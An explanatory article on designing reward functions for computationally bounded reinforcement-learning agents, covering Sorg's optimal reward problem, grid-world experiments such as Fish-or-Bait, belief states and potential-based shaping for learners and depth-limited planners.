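# Reward function design for computationally bounded agents under partial observability

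## What do reward, limited computation and partial observability mean?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence that studies programs that learn how to act from numerical feedback. The program, or agent, takes actions in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each one, and tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. Reward function design means choosing the rule that produces those numbers. Textbook problems come with a rule, such as the score of a game, but in other problems someone has to write it. The agent they write it for has limited computing power, limited time to learn and, usually, an incomplete view of its environment.

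*The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) includes a toy problem small enough to work out by hand. A simulated bird lives on a three-by-three grid, which walls divide into three horizontal corridors. The corridors are joined at the left and closed at the right. One worm lies at the closed end of one corridor. The bird can move one square north, south, east or west, and it can eat the worm if it is on the same square. Eating makes the bird full for one time step, after which it is hungry again. A new worm immediately replaces the eaten one at the closed end of one of the other two corridors, chosen at random.

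The problem has two versions. In one, the bird sees where the worm is. In the other, the bird notices the worm only when standing on it. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, also used this second version.

### The vocabulary, with the worm in view

At each time step the agent receives an observation and picks an action. In the easy version, the observation consists of the bird's square, the worm's square and whether the bird is hungry. The history is the record of all observations and actions so far, in order. Sorg defines an agent as a rule that takes any history and gives a probability for each action. The environment is a rule that takes the history and the chosen action and gives a probability for each possible next observation. A policy is a mapping from the information the agent uses to its actions, and learning means changing the policy.

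A stretch of the bird's life yields a sequence of rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, and the return boils that sequence down to one number. It can be the average reward per step. It can also be the discounted sum

r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. At γ = 0.99, postponing a worm by ten steps cuts its worth by about a tenth; at γ = 0.5 it cuts it by a factor of about a thousand. A value function gives the return an agent can expect from a given situation onward under a given policy. The version that matters most here is Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible afterwards. An agent with the right Q-values need only pick the action with the highest one.

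When the worm is in view, the agent can predict what comes next from the current observation and its action, and earlier history adds nothing to the prediction. This is the Markov property, and an observation that has it is a state. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a problem built on such states. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a distribution over starting states and a discount factor. In an MDP, an agent can choose its actions from the current state alone without doing any worse.

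### Learning and planning

Q-learning estimates Q-values from experience, without any model of how the world works. The agent keeps a table with one entry per pair of state and action. Having taken action a in state s, received reward r and landed in state s′, it updates the entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ]

The bracket holds the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, according to the current table. The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves towards that total. Suppose that every entry starts at zero, becoming full gives a reward of 1, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. The first time the bird eats at the end of the top corridor, the entry for eating there rises to 0.1. The next time it steps onto a worm in that square, the entry for the step rises to 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.01. Value spreads back along the corridor in small amounts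 at first, so it takes many meals before the entries near the junction are useful.

Most of the time the agent takes the action with the highest entry, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one to keep exploring. The table converges to the correct values in the limit of endless experience if the states are Markov, the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and α shrinks at a suitable rate.

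A planning agent builds a model and thinks ahead. Sorg's bird counts how often action a followed observation o, and how often observation o′ came next; the ratio of the two counts is its estimate T̂(o′ | o, a) of the transition probability. It then computes the value of each action k steps deep:

Qₖ(o, a) = Σₒ′ T̂(o′ | o, a) [ R(o, a, o′) + γ maxₐ′ Qₖ₋₁(o′, a′) ], with Q₀ = 0

At depth 0 all actions tie and the bird moves at random. At depth 1 it chooses the action with the highest immediate reward. Each further level adds the best value the bird can get from wherever the action leads. The longest trip in this world, from the end of the top corridor to a worm at the end of the bottom one, takes six moves and a peck. Sorg's planner counts the reward one step later, when the bird is already full, so it needs a depth of eight. If a bird plans only three steps deep and stands far from the worm,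 it finds no reward on any branch, so its actions all tie again and it moves at random.

The computation needed for planning grows quickly with depth. With five actions, a planner that writes out every sequence of eight has 390,625 to consider, and each extra step multiplies that number by five. In the nine-square world, the planner can instead store one value per state and action and reapply the formula until the values settle, which amounts to unlimited depth. This method fails once a world has too many states to list.

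### When the worm is hidden

Now suppose the bird cannot see the worm from a distance. It has eaten at the top, then walked to the end of the middle corridor and found nothing. A new worm never appears where the last one was, so the worm must be at the bottom. If the bird had eaten at the bottom before trying the middle, the worm would have to be at the top. Back at the junction, the bird should turn south in the first case and north in the second, but in both cases it observes only that it is at the junction, that it is hungry and that there is no worm there.

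Such an environment is non-Markovian from the agent's perspective, because the current observation is not enough to predict what follows. It is usually modeled as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), for which the standard reference is *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998). A POMDP is an MDP with an added observation function, which gives the probability of each observation in each underlying state. The environment is still Markovian in these states, but the agent can't see them, so a good policy has to draw on the history.

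The history grows without end, but the agent can condense it. A belief state is a probability distribution over the hidden states, computed from everything the agent has observed and done. If b(x) is the probability the agent gives to hidden state x, then after action a and observation o Bayes' rule gives the new belief

b′(i) = Σₓ b(x) p(i, o | x, a) ÷ Σⱼ Σₓ b(x) p(j, o | x, a)

where p(i, o | x, a) is the probability that action a in state x leads to state i and produces observation o. The division only makes the probabilities add up to one. The bird always knows its own square, so its uncertainty comes down to three numbers, for top, middle and bottom. After a meal at the top they are (0, ½, ½). After a fruitless visit to the middle they are (0, 0, 1). The belief state keeps everything in the history that matters for the future, which makes it a Markov state in its own right, and an agent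 that plans perfectly over belief states does as well as its eyesight permits.

Any two neighbouring corridor ends are five moves apart, and the top and bottom ends are six apart. A bird that sees the worm therefore needs 6⅓ steps per worm on average, counting the peck. A bird that cannot see it, but keeps a perfect belief state and tries the nearer candidate first, needs 8⅔. The difference of 2⅓ steps comes from not seeing the worm, and no amount of computation can remove it. A less capable bird may need more than 8⅔ steps, but a better agent with the same eyes would avoid the extra ones.

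Tao and colleagues draw the same distinction by comparing three Battleship players: one who learns only whether the last shot hit, one who has a full chart of past hits and misses, and one who can see the ships. Memory can make the first player as good as the second. The third player's performance is an upper bound that is often out of reach.

Updating a belief state requires correct probabilities for how the hidden world works, and the belief has one component for every hidden state. Rodriguez, Parr and Koller considered learning with belief states promising for small problems but limited in large ones, where computing or even representing the full belief becomes intractable. Practical agents instead use an agent state, a limited summary of history that they update as they go. Tao and colleagues write this memory as mₜ = μ(oₜ, aₜ, mₜ₋₁), where the new summary depends on the latest observation,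 the latest action and the old summary. A recurrent neural network can learn the function μ. The simplest agent state is the latest observation by itself.

### What makes an agent bounded

An agent is bounded when limits on its computation, memory, modelling or learning time keep it from the best possible behaviour. The bird that plans three steps ahead is bounded even when it can see the worm. A bird that could plan any number of steps ahead, but remembers nothing beyond its present observation, is bounded when the worm is hidden.

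Wrong assumptions cause a different kind of problem. Sorg and Singh and colleagues both gave the hidden-worm bird a model that treats each observation as if it were a complete state. The model's counts for the end of the top corridor combine visits where the bird found a worm with visits where it didn't, so the model still predicts some chance of food in a square the bird has just found empty. Singh and colleagues say that the model "hallucinates" food. More planning doesn't help, because the bird would still be planning with a wrong model.

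An agent's time is also limited. Singh and colleagues let each bird live for 10,000 steps. A convergence guarantee that holds only in the limit is of little use to an agent with a fixed lifespan, because the total over its life matters, including the early part when it still acts clumsily.

What would it mean for an agent like this to do well? In 1995 Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed an answer that later work on reward design took up. They start from the classical ideal, perfect rationality. Let V(f, E) be the expected utility of behaviour f across a set E of environments, where f maps every possible sequence of perceptions to an action. A perfectly rational agent has

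f* = the f that maximises V(f, E), over all possible behaviours

The trouble is that f ranges over behaviours that no machine can produce in time. A chess program that searched every line to the end would pick the right move and lose on the clock long before it had found it. So Russell and Subramanian fix the machine M first, and let l range over the programs that M can run:

l* = the l that maximises V(l, M, E), over all programs for M

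An agent that runs l* is bounded-optimal. It may play worse moves than the ideal player, but no other program on the same machine would do better on average.

One of their simpler results illustrates this shift. A machine must act by a fixed deadline and can choose from several decision procedures, each with a known running time and decision quality. The best program runs only the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. For example, if three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and deliver quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, the bounded-optimal program for a six-second deadline runs the 5-second procedure, even though the 7-second one makes better decisions.

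The best program can be hard to find. Russell and Subramanian wrote that they were not ready to name it for chess on a computer with eight megabytes of memory. It is easy to find for the bird with the worm in view, because it would be a stored list of routes with no planning. The limit on planning depth is interesting because it represents worlds where no designer can write that list and the agent has to work out its own behaviour from a goal.

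### The two jobs of a reward function

In Russell and Subramanian's framework, the utility function is external to the agent and defines the designer's problem. The program that best solves this problem may or may not contain a copy of the function. Standard reinforcement learning, as Sorg observes, instead uses one reward function both to define the designer's problem and to guide the agent.

The first purpose of reward is to state the goal. If the bird gets 1 for each step on which it is full and 0 otherwise, its total reward over its life is the number of worms it ate. A designer can use that total to compare birds, and the birds need never receive it. The second purpose is to guide behaviour. When the same rewards are used in the bracket of the Q-learning update, or as R in the planning formula, they determine which values rise and which way the bird turns at the junction. If the designer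 changes only the numbers on the scorecard, the birds may rank differently but their behaviour won't change. Changing the numbers inside the update can alter how the birds behave, even though the designer still judges them by the same scorecard.

The designer's reward, also called the objective, external or fitness-based reward, measures how well the agent achieves what the designer wants. The agent's reward, also called the internal or subjective reward, is the one the agent is built to maximise. In conventional practice they are the same function. Even then the two returns can differ, because the discount factor is part of the agent. For example, Sorg's bird plans with γ = 0.99, while its designer counts average worms per step without discounting.

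Someone has to choose a reinforcement learning agent's reward, though diagrams tend to obscure this by showing the reward as a signal from the environment. Sorg points out that the world rarely supplies suitable rewards. Someone has to build the component that turns a full stomach into a 1, and that component is as much a part of the machine as the planner is. Whoever builds it also decides what the reward may depend on. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, or on the current state, the action and the next state. A history-based reward may also depend on the agent's earlier observations and actions, such as how long ago it last tried a particular corridor. Sorg calls the task of choosing the agent's reward that best serves the designer the optimal reward problem.

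## Why give an agent a reward that differs from the designer's goal?

Suppose a designer wants a chess program to win as many games as possible. The obvious reward is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but that reward comes only at the end of each game, and a program that looks only a few moves ahead rarely reaches it in its search. Sorg suggests that it might help to also reward the program for taking the opponent's queen. Although the designer doesn't care about capturing queens for its own sake, the program may win more games with this added reward than with the win-loss reward alone.

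A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may also win fewer games. A stronger program with the same reward could take a queen that a good player would leave on the board. The designer therefore needs a way to compare rewards that accounts for which agent will receive them.

### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, first set out such a comparison, with evolution in the designer's place. Sorg restated it for a designer with one agent to build:

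R* = arg max over R in 𝓡 of E[ U(h) | h ∼ M⟨G(R)⟩ ]

In the formula, G is an agent in which everything but the reward is fixed, including the learning algorithm, planning depth, memory and learning rate. G(R) is that agent with R as its reward. M is the environment, and M⟨G(R)⟩ is the probability distribution over the histories that can result when the agent runs in it. U(h) is the designer's return for one such history h, the sum of the designer's reward along it. E averages this return over all possible histories, weighted by their probability. 𝓡 is the set of candidate rewards, and "arg max" picks the one with the highest average return, which is called R*.

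The agent's reward R appears in only one place, inside G(R), so it can affect the designer's return only through what the agent does.

The optimal reward problem takes the designer's reward, U, as correct. Sorg gives the example of a self-driving car that uses the hard shoulder because nobody thought to penalise it. In that case U doesn't express the designer's goal, so a better solution to the optimal reward problem wouldn't help.

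If 𝓡 contains the designer's own reward, Rₒ, then an agent with the optimal reward, R*, does at least as well on average as the same agent with Rₒ. Let J(R) be the expected designer's return when the agent has reward R. Since R* maximizes J over 𝓡, J(R*) ≥ J(Rₒ). This holds for any agent, even one that learns poorly or discounts future rewards when the designer doesn't.

The guarantee assumes that Rₒ is among the candidates. Sorg allows for a designer who cares about things the agent cannot observe. The agent may then be unable to compute Rₒ, in which case Rₒ is not a candidate and the guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee also covers only the true maximum of J. A real search estimates J from a limited number of runs, so it can pick a reward that scored well by chance.

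### When can a different reward help?

The guarantee leaves open whether R* does any better than Rₒ. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) address this question by separating the reward from the agent's other settings, which they call θ. A designer may reuse the settings that worked last time, look for the best ones that the available machine can run, or, if there are no limits, choose any mapping from histories to actions. Combining these three cases with two choices of reward gives six types of agent.

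| | Settings the designer already favours | Best settings within the machine's limits | Best settings without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's reward | A: conventional | B: θ-optimal | C: θ-unbounded |
| Best agent's reward | D: F-optimal | E: boundedly optimal | F: unbounded |

The designer's return ranks all six, whichever reward they use internally. The ranking is partial:

A ≤ B ≤ C ≤ F, A ≤ D ≤ E ≤ F, and B ≤ E

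Each inequality has the same proof as the guarantee. Moving right in the table adds settings to choose from, moving down adds rewards, and adding options cannot lower the maximum. No such inequality relates B and D, so a designer with time to tune only the planner or the reward can't tell from the table which will help more.

Sorg and colleagues also conjectured that an unbounded agent gains nothing from a special reward. Their paper states this as a tie between E and F, but its reasoning, that an unbounded agent can already maximise the designer's return, implies a tie between C and F. Sorg's dissertation states the conjecture in that second form, which follows from the definitions. If the designer can choose any behaviour, the best one is already available under the designer's reward, so no other reward can improve on it. For example, a bird that sees the worm and plans far enough ahead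 already takes the shortest route, so a new reward can't help it get there faster.

The room for improvement is therefore the gap between B and C, which is what the designer loses because of the machine's limits. Sorg and colleagues conjectured that E does strictly better than B in many environments. If B earned 60, C earned 100 and E earned 85, the better reward would have recovered 25 of the 40 lost points, and those 25 points are the mitigation. Finding the best settings within a machine's limits is usually intractable, so their experiments compare A with an approximate D, using one agent with fixed settings and two different rewards.

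### Fish or bait

Sorg's clearest example is a simulated six-by-six grid with barriers. The top right corner holds an endless supply of worms and the bottom right corner an endless supply of fish. The agent can move in four directions, pick up a worm or eat. It can carry one worm at a time, and it needs a worm as bait to catch and eat a fish. Eating anywhere else uses up the worm it is carrying. The agent observes its location, whether it is carrying a worm and how hungry it is, which makes the problem fully Markovian.

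The designer's reward is 0.04 for a worm, 1.0 for a fish and 0 for every step without food. The designer adds up these rewards until a fixed horizon, and Sorg repeated the experiment for horizons from 1,000 to 50,000 steps, at intervals of 1,000. The agent is a Q-learner with a table that starts at zero, a learning rate of 0.1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a one-in-ten chance of a random action at each step. The agent cannot tell from its observations how much time is left.

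A candidate reward consists of three numbers between −1 and 1: one for having just eaten a fish, one for having just eaten a worm and one for neither. Sorg tried 39 values for each number, which makes 59,319 combinations, including the designer's own reward.

A designer can write down the same preferences in many ways. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) points out that rewards that lead to the same optimal behaviour can still differ in how fast an agent learns it. To make the comparison fair, Sorg therefore also tuned the designer's reward, adding a constant c to all three numbers and finding the best c for each horizon. The constant adds the same total to every life of a given length, so it doesn't change the designer's ranking of lives. It does change learning, because it shifts the true Q-values by c/(1 − γ), or 100c, while the table still starts at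 zero. With c = −0.05 the true values fall by 5, so untried actions look better than they are and the agent explores more.

The agent with the freely tuned reward did better at every horizon than the agent with the best order-preserving reward. At horizons up to 25,000 steps, its lead was small and it ate almost entirely worms. At 26,000 it switched to fish, and its lead grew sharply. The other agent made the same switch only at about 40,000, and beyond that point the gap stayed at around 450, equivalent to 450 fish.

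The timing of the early switch fits a simple calculation. Getting a worm on every one of 26,000 steps would earn 1,040. The agent needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish, and it can match the 1,040 in the remaining 14,000 by catching a fish about every 13 steps. With a shorter horizon, the agent loses more by learning to fish than it gains.

The order-preserving reward delays the switch so long because worms are easy to find and give an immediate reward. If the agent stands in the worm corner and eats at every step, its Q-value there climbs towards 0.04 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 4, and nearby squares gain value because they lead back to the worms. The route to the fish has no such value at first. Adding a constant can encourage early exploration, but eating worms forever remains worth 4 more than staying hungry forever, so the agent still has a strong reason to stay near the worms.

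### How a reversed preference can serve the designer

The tuned reward changes with the horizon in ways the designer's numbers would not suggest. At horizons below 12,000, eating a worm brings a small positive reward and eating a fish brings none, because the agent has no time to learn to fish. Between 12,000 and 25,000, eating a worm brings a large positive reward and eating a fish brings a large penalty. From 26,000 on, eating a fish brings the large reward and eating a worm brings the large penalty.

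In the middle range of horizons, the designer values a fish 25 times as much as a worm and yet builds an agent that avoids fish. This is because the designer's preferences concern whole lifetimes, and the agent can achieve only some of them. With a horizon of 20,000 steps, for example, the best lifetime would be spent fishing from the first step, but the agent doesn't yet know how to fish. It can eat worms throughout, which is worth at most 800 if a fish counts as 1. Or it can spend 12,000 steps learning to fish and 8,000 fishing, which is worth roughly 600 at a fish every 13 steps. The designer therefore prefers an agent that eats worms throughout.

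An agent with the designer's reward can't make that choice because it doesn't know the deadline. Catching a fish by luck adds 0.1 to the relevant entry in its table, compared with 0.004 for a first worm, and further visits spread that value back along the route. The agent begins to learn something it will never have time to use. If fish carry a penalty, the same catch lowers the entry and the agent goes back to worms. The designer knows the deadline and has built that knowledge into the reward through the penalty.

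At long horizons, the penalty on worms has the opposite effect. The designer would rather the agent ate a worm than nothing, but an agent rewarded for eating worms keeps eating the ones it needs as bait. With the penalty, the agent is no longer drawn to the worm corner or to eating the worm it is carrying.

The best reward also depends on how the agent explores. One random action in six is "eat", and the walk from the worms to the fish takes at least five moves. The agent accidentally eats its bait on about 8% of such walks if it has a 10% chance of acting randomly at each step, and on about 35% if that chance is 50%. Sorg found that the more randomly the agent acts, the longer the horizon has to be before the tuned reward favours fish.

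The reward tuned for the slow learner would not suit a better agent. With a horizon of 20,000, an agent that knew the grid from the start would do best to fish, but this reward would keep it eating worms for its whole lifetime.

The experiment does not show that the reversal was necessary. Every candidate reward depended only on hunger, so none could guide the agent along the route to the fish. Sorg acknowledges that adding a constant is only one way to preserve the designer's ranking. Another is potential-based shaping, which adds the discounted change in some function of the state and leaves the optimal policies unchanged. A function that rose as the agent carried bait along the route might have taught it to fish much sooner without any penalty on worms, but the designer would have to know the route to write that function.

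### Is the guarantee empty?

Singh and colleagues say that the agent with the optimal reward does at least as well "by definition", so the guarantee would hold even if every alternative reward were useless. Evidence is needed to show that the gain is ever more than zero, and Sorg notes that this isn't obvious. An agent that is bad at maximising the designer's return will usually be bad at maximising other returns too. The 450 fish in Fish-or-Bait therefore don't follow from the definition. A different reward helps there because some targets are easier for this agent to learn than others, and pursuing an easier one happens to produce good results by the designer's standard.

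### Why not improve the agent instead?

Sorg and colleagues argue that a reward that differs from the designer's goal can help because designers work on machines with fixed computing power. A faster learning algorithm seems the natural fix for a slow learner, but even the best agent a machine can run may perform worse than an ideal agent, which would need no special reward. A better reward can narrow that gap.

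Some of their results suggest that a designer can gain more by tuning the reward than by improving other parts of the agent. In the worm world, a tuned reward sometimes helped a bird at least as much as two extra steps of planning, which can multiply the computation by 25. They also tested a Q-learner on Acrobot, a standard problem in which a two-jointed arm has to swing its tip above a line. The designer can choose how finely the learner represents the arm's state. From many starting points, tuning the reward helped more than adjusting this resolution further.

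These comparisons still don't test the best available agent rewarded for the designer's goal against the best available agent with a better reward. Sorg argues that a single fixed agent is a very small set of available agents, so the claim holds for that set. This is logically correct, but it gives little indication of how much a better reward would still help after serious tuning of the agent. The evolutionary experiments by Singh and colleagues come closer. They scored each reward with the best learning rate and exploration rate from a coarse grid, so the agent was tuned for the conventional reward too. In one experiment, only eating counted towards the score, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Every reward that beat the best conventional one there included a penalty for thirst.

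A more radical objection is that a bounded agent need not maximise a reward at all, since Russell and Subramanian's bounded-optimal program does not have to contain one. Sorg replies that a search over rewards need not exclude any behaviour. For any policy, a designer can give the agent 0 for the action the policy prescribes and −1 for every other action, and a planner that looks one step ahead will then follow the policy in any environment. At the other extreme, a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise leaves the agent to work out everything else. A designer can choose anything in between, and Sorg expects rewards to transfer to new environments better than fixed policies do, because the agent replans with what it has learned about the new environment.

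To assign 0 and −1 correctly, the reward function has to determine the right action in every situation, so the hard computation moves from the agent to the reward function. Sorg concedes that all of the agent's computation could be moved this way, and that the dissertation does not count the computation needed to produce the reward. A fair comparison would include it, since the agent and its reward function usually run on the same machine.

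### Should a reward say how as well as what?

Reward design of this kind also breaks a rule in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning that a reward should specify what the agent should achieve, not how. Much experience supports this rule. Sorg describes how Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and added a small bonus for riding towards it. The agent rode in circles because there was no matching penalty for riding away.

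Singh and colleagues accept the rule as a warning to designers who add such hints by intuition. They found their own rewards through an extensive search that scored every candidate by the designer's return, so a reward that sent the agent round in circles would have scored badly. Their defence therefore depends on a search that takes a lot of computation. Running each of the 59,319 Fish-or-Bait candidates once, at the longest horizon, takes about three billion steps to help an agent that lives for 50,000. Sorg admits that the dissertation shows a benefit only if one ignores the computation needed to find the solution. Later work calls this weak mitigation, and calls it strong mitigation when the benefit remains after that computation is counted. The same research group pursued strong mitigation in a grant summarised on Grantome. The project report there describes one way to spread the computation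 over many tasks, in which the system learns from experience how to turn each new designer's reward into a suitable reward for the agent.

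## What helps an agent that cannot plan far or learn fast?

The search in Fish-or-Bait had to run the agent with every candidate reward. Potential-based shaping avoids this search. The designer makes a rough guess of how promising each state is, and a fixed formula turns the guess into extra reward. This is the standard way to speed up an agent that observes the full state, and there is a proof that the extra reward leaves the best policies unchanged. The proof assumes an agent that can find those policies, so it does not settle whether shaping helps a bounded agent.

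### Extra reward that cancels out

The designer's guess takes the form of a function Φ, the potential, which assigns a number to every state. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proposed adding the following amount to the ordinary reward whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′:

F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the bird can see the worm, γ is 0.99, and the potential is minus the number of moves to the worm. A step from six moves away to five earns 0.99 × (−5) + 6 = 1.05. The step back earns 0.99 × (−6) + 5 = −0.94. With the second amount discounted by one step, the round trip is worth about 0.12, exactly what the bird would get for standing still for two steps. The potential penalizes moving away from the goal, which the reward for Randløv and Alstrøm's circling bicycle did not.

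The same cancellation works on any path. Along the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does every later term except the last. After T steps, what remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If Φ is bounded and γ is less than 1, the first part goes to zero as T grows, and the total approaches −Φ(s₀). A policy doesn't affect the state it starts from, so every policy's return from s₀ shifts by the same amount, and the best policy is still the best. The optimal Q-values shift in the same way, as *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) sets out. Each action's new value is its old value minus Φ(s), and subtracting the same number from every action's value in a state doesn't change which is highest.

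In tasks that end, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) could differ between endings, so designers usually set the potential of final states to zero. The term also remains when the return covers only a fixed number of steps. *On The Sample Efficiency Of Abstractions And Potential-based Reward Shaping* (2024) analyses the resulting bias and notes that limited computation usually makes such a cut-off necessary.

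Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that if a bonus for moving between states doesn't have this form, it makes a worse policy optimal in at least one environment. A designer who knows more about the environment may still be able to use such a bonus safely.

The guarantee can fail if the potential depends on the action as well as the state. The amount subtracted then differs between actions, so the agent has to add the potential back before it chooses. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method for converting any Markov reward into a potential-based one. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Behboudian and colleagues later showed that this conversion can change the optimal policy. Behboudian and colleagues instead let the designer choose any bonus, which shrinks to zero by the end of training.

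### Shaping as a head start

What does shaping do to a learner, if it leaves the destination alone? Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gave an exact answer for Q-learning. Take two learners. One starts with the table Q₀ and receives the shaping reward F. The other starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives only the ordinary reward. Now feed both the same experience: action a in state s, reward r, next state s′. The shaped learner moves its entry in proportion to the error

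r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The other learner's entries are higher by Φ, so its error is

r + γ maxₐ′ [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

These are the same number, so both tables change by the same amount and still differ by exactly Φ after the update. By induction, they always will. The usual rules for picking an action, including the greedy rule with occasional random moves, depend only on the differences between the actions' values within a state, so the two learners behave identically.

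A designer with a table-based learner can thus skip the shaping and write the guess straight into the table. The "order-preserving" agent in Fish-or-Bait was already a shaped agent, with the least informative potential possible. A potential of 5 in every state gives F = 0.99 × 5 − 5 = −0.05 at every step, which is the constant c = −0.05 that made the learner explore more.

Wiewiora's result also explains how shaping can slow learning. When the task is to reach a goal, a learner whose initial values are too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal even once, whereas one whose initial values are too high finds it in polynomial time if the environment is deterministic. A bad potential can have the same effect as changing the initial values from too high to too low. The learner will still converge to the right policy, but perhaps not within its lifetime.

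The ideal potential is the optimal value function V*, the return from each state under the best policy. If the table starts at V*(s) for every action, the best action's entry is already correct. The other entries are either correct or too high, and a few tries will fix those that are too high. A designer who knew V* would have little need for a learning agent, so practical potentials are cruder. Ng and colleagues gave methods for building them from the distance to a goal or from the subgoals an agent has reached. Sorg also describes systems that learn a model from experience, solve it approximately and use the resulting values as the potential, so no human has to supply the guess.

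### What shaping does to a short-sighted planner

A planner of depth d adds up only d rewards along each branch of its search tree. The shaping terms cancel as before, but the sum stops at

γᵈ Φ(leaf) − Φ(root)

All branches share the root, so Φ(root) doesn't affect the choice between them. This leaves a score for the state at the end of each branch. Sorg, Singh and Lewis used this cancellation in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* to prove that shaping a planner is effectively the same as scoring its leaves. They built on *Potential-Based Shaping in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov (2008), which had adapted shaping to agents that learn a model.

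In 1950, Claude Shannon described how a chess program could search a few moves ahead and then score the resulting positions, for instance by counting pieces. Chess programmers have used this method ever since. Rewarding the program for taking the opponent's queen, and penalizing it equally for losing its own, has the same effect as counting queens in those positions.

For the bird, a leaf score can replace nearly all of the planning. If a meal counts as 1 when eaten and the potential is −0.1 times the number of moves to the worm, a bird that plans one step ahead always steps closer. When it reaches the worm, eating is worth 1 plus the discounted potential of the next state, or about 1 − 0.54 = 0.46, because the new worm is five or six moves away. Bumping into the wall and staying beside the worm is worth 0, so the bird eats. It does as well as a bird that plans eight steps ahead.

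Without the factor of 0.1, however, the same bird starves. Eating is now worth 1 − 5.4 = −4.4, and standing next to the worm is worth 0, so the bird stands there forever. An unlimited planner would eat in both cases, since the theorem holds for a potential of any size. But the theorem is about optimal policies, so it doesn't guarantee that a short-sighted planner will eat, and the size of the potential can determine whether it does.

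If Φ is V*, a planner with a correct model that averages exactly over all possible next states acts optimally at any depth of one or more. Sorg concludes that no other reward can beat the best leaf score for a planner whose only limit is its depth.

### A reward for not repeating oneself

A good leaf score for the bird requires a map of the walls. Sorg and colleagues tested a reward that needs much less knowledge. They kept the worm visible and varied the planning depth from 0 to 9. The agent's reward was a weighted sum of two parts: one for being full, and a recency bonus of

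1 − 1/c

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. If it did so on the previous step, the bonus is 0. After two steps it is 0.5, after ten it is 0.9, and it keeps creeping towards 1.

For each planning depth, Sorg and colleagues searched for the two weights that gave the most worms over 10,000 steps. They then ran the reward with those weights and the designer's reward for 200,000 steps each, averaging the results over 200 trials. They made these runs long to measure how well the bird does once it knows its world, so that faster learning could not explain the gain.

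The tuned reward's clear gains came at planning depths between 0 and 8, and some matched the benefit of two extra levels of planning. At depth 0 it changed nothing, because a bird that doesn't plan never uses its reward. It also made no difference from depth 8 onwards, where the designer's reward already produced the best behaviour, about 0.158 worms per step.

When the worm is farther away than the bird can plan, the bird's actions tie under the designer's reward and it moves at random. This is a very slow way to search the grid: a bird that only moves at random eats about 0.006 worms per step, or one every 167 steps. The recency bonus breaks the ties in favour of whatever the bird has not done lately, so it sweeps through the corridors until the worm comes within range and the reward for eating can guide it. Because the worm moves after every meal, the bird must keep searching, and the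 bonus never fades. Exploration bonuses that come with learning guarantees usually fade as the agent's knowledge grows.

This result is in some tension with Sorg's conclusion about leaf scores. Once the bird has learned its model, depth is its only limit, so using V* as the leaf score would have closed the entire gap. Even the crude distance potential above would have done so at depth 1. The experiment compares the recency bonus only with the designer's unshaped reward. It is good evidence that a different reward can compensate for shallow planning, but it doesn't show that the reward had to change the optimal policy to do so. The recency bonus does have the advantage that it carries over to a new map unchanged, whereas the distance potential has to be worked out again.

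### Where the route matters

Even the best leaf score may fall short for some kinds of bounded planner. Suppose two routes of the same length share a start and an end, but one runs past a pit. A potential adds the same amount to both routes, because the terms for the intermediate steps cancel and leave only those for the end points. A general reward can penalise the steps near the pit, a property Sorg calls path dependence.

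A planner that computes exact averages gains nothing from path dependence, because its averages already include the danger of the pit. But exact averages take too much computation in large worlds, so practical planners sample. Sparse Sampling, for example, draws a fixed number of possible next states for each action and ignores the rest. Its value estimates are noisy, and taking the highest estimate at each level tends to make them too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The higher of the two averages +0.5. This error arises at every level of the tree, so a deeper search accumulates more of it.

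UCT, a planner that became popular in game-playing programs, simulates complete sequences of moves instead of building a full tree. It gradually favours the actions that have done well and values each action by its average result. The early simulations include many poor moves, and their results stay in the average. A square next to a pit may get a low value just because the first few simulations moved from there into the pit. A leaf score is added only at the end of a sequence, too late to correct such errors higher up in the tree, while a general reward can act on every step.

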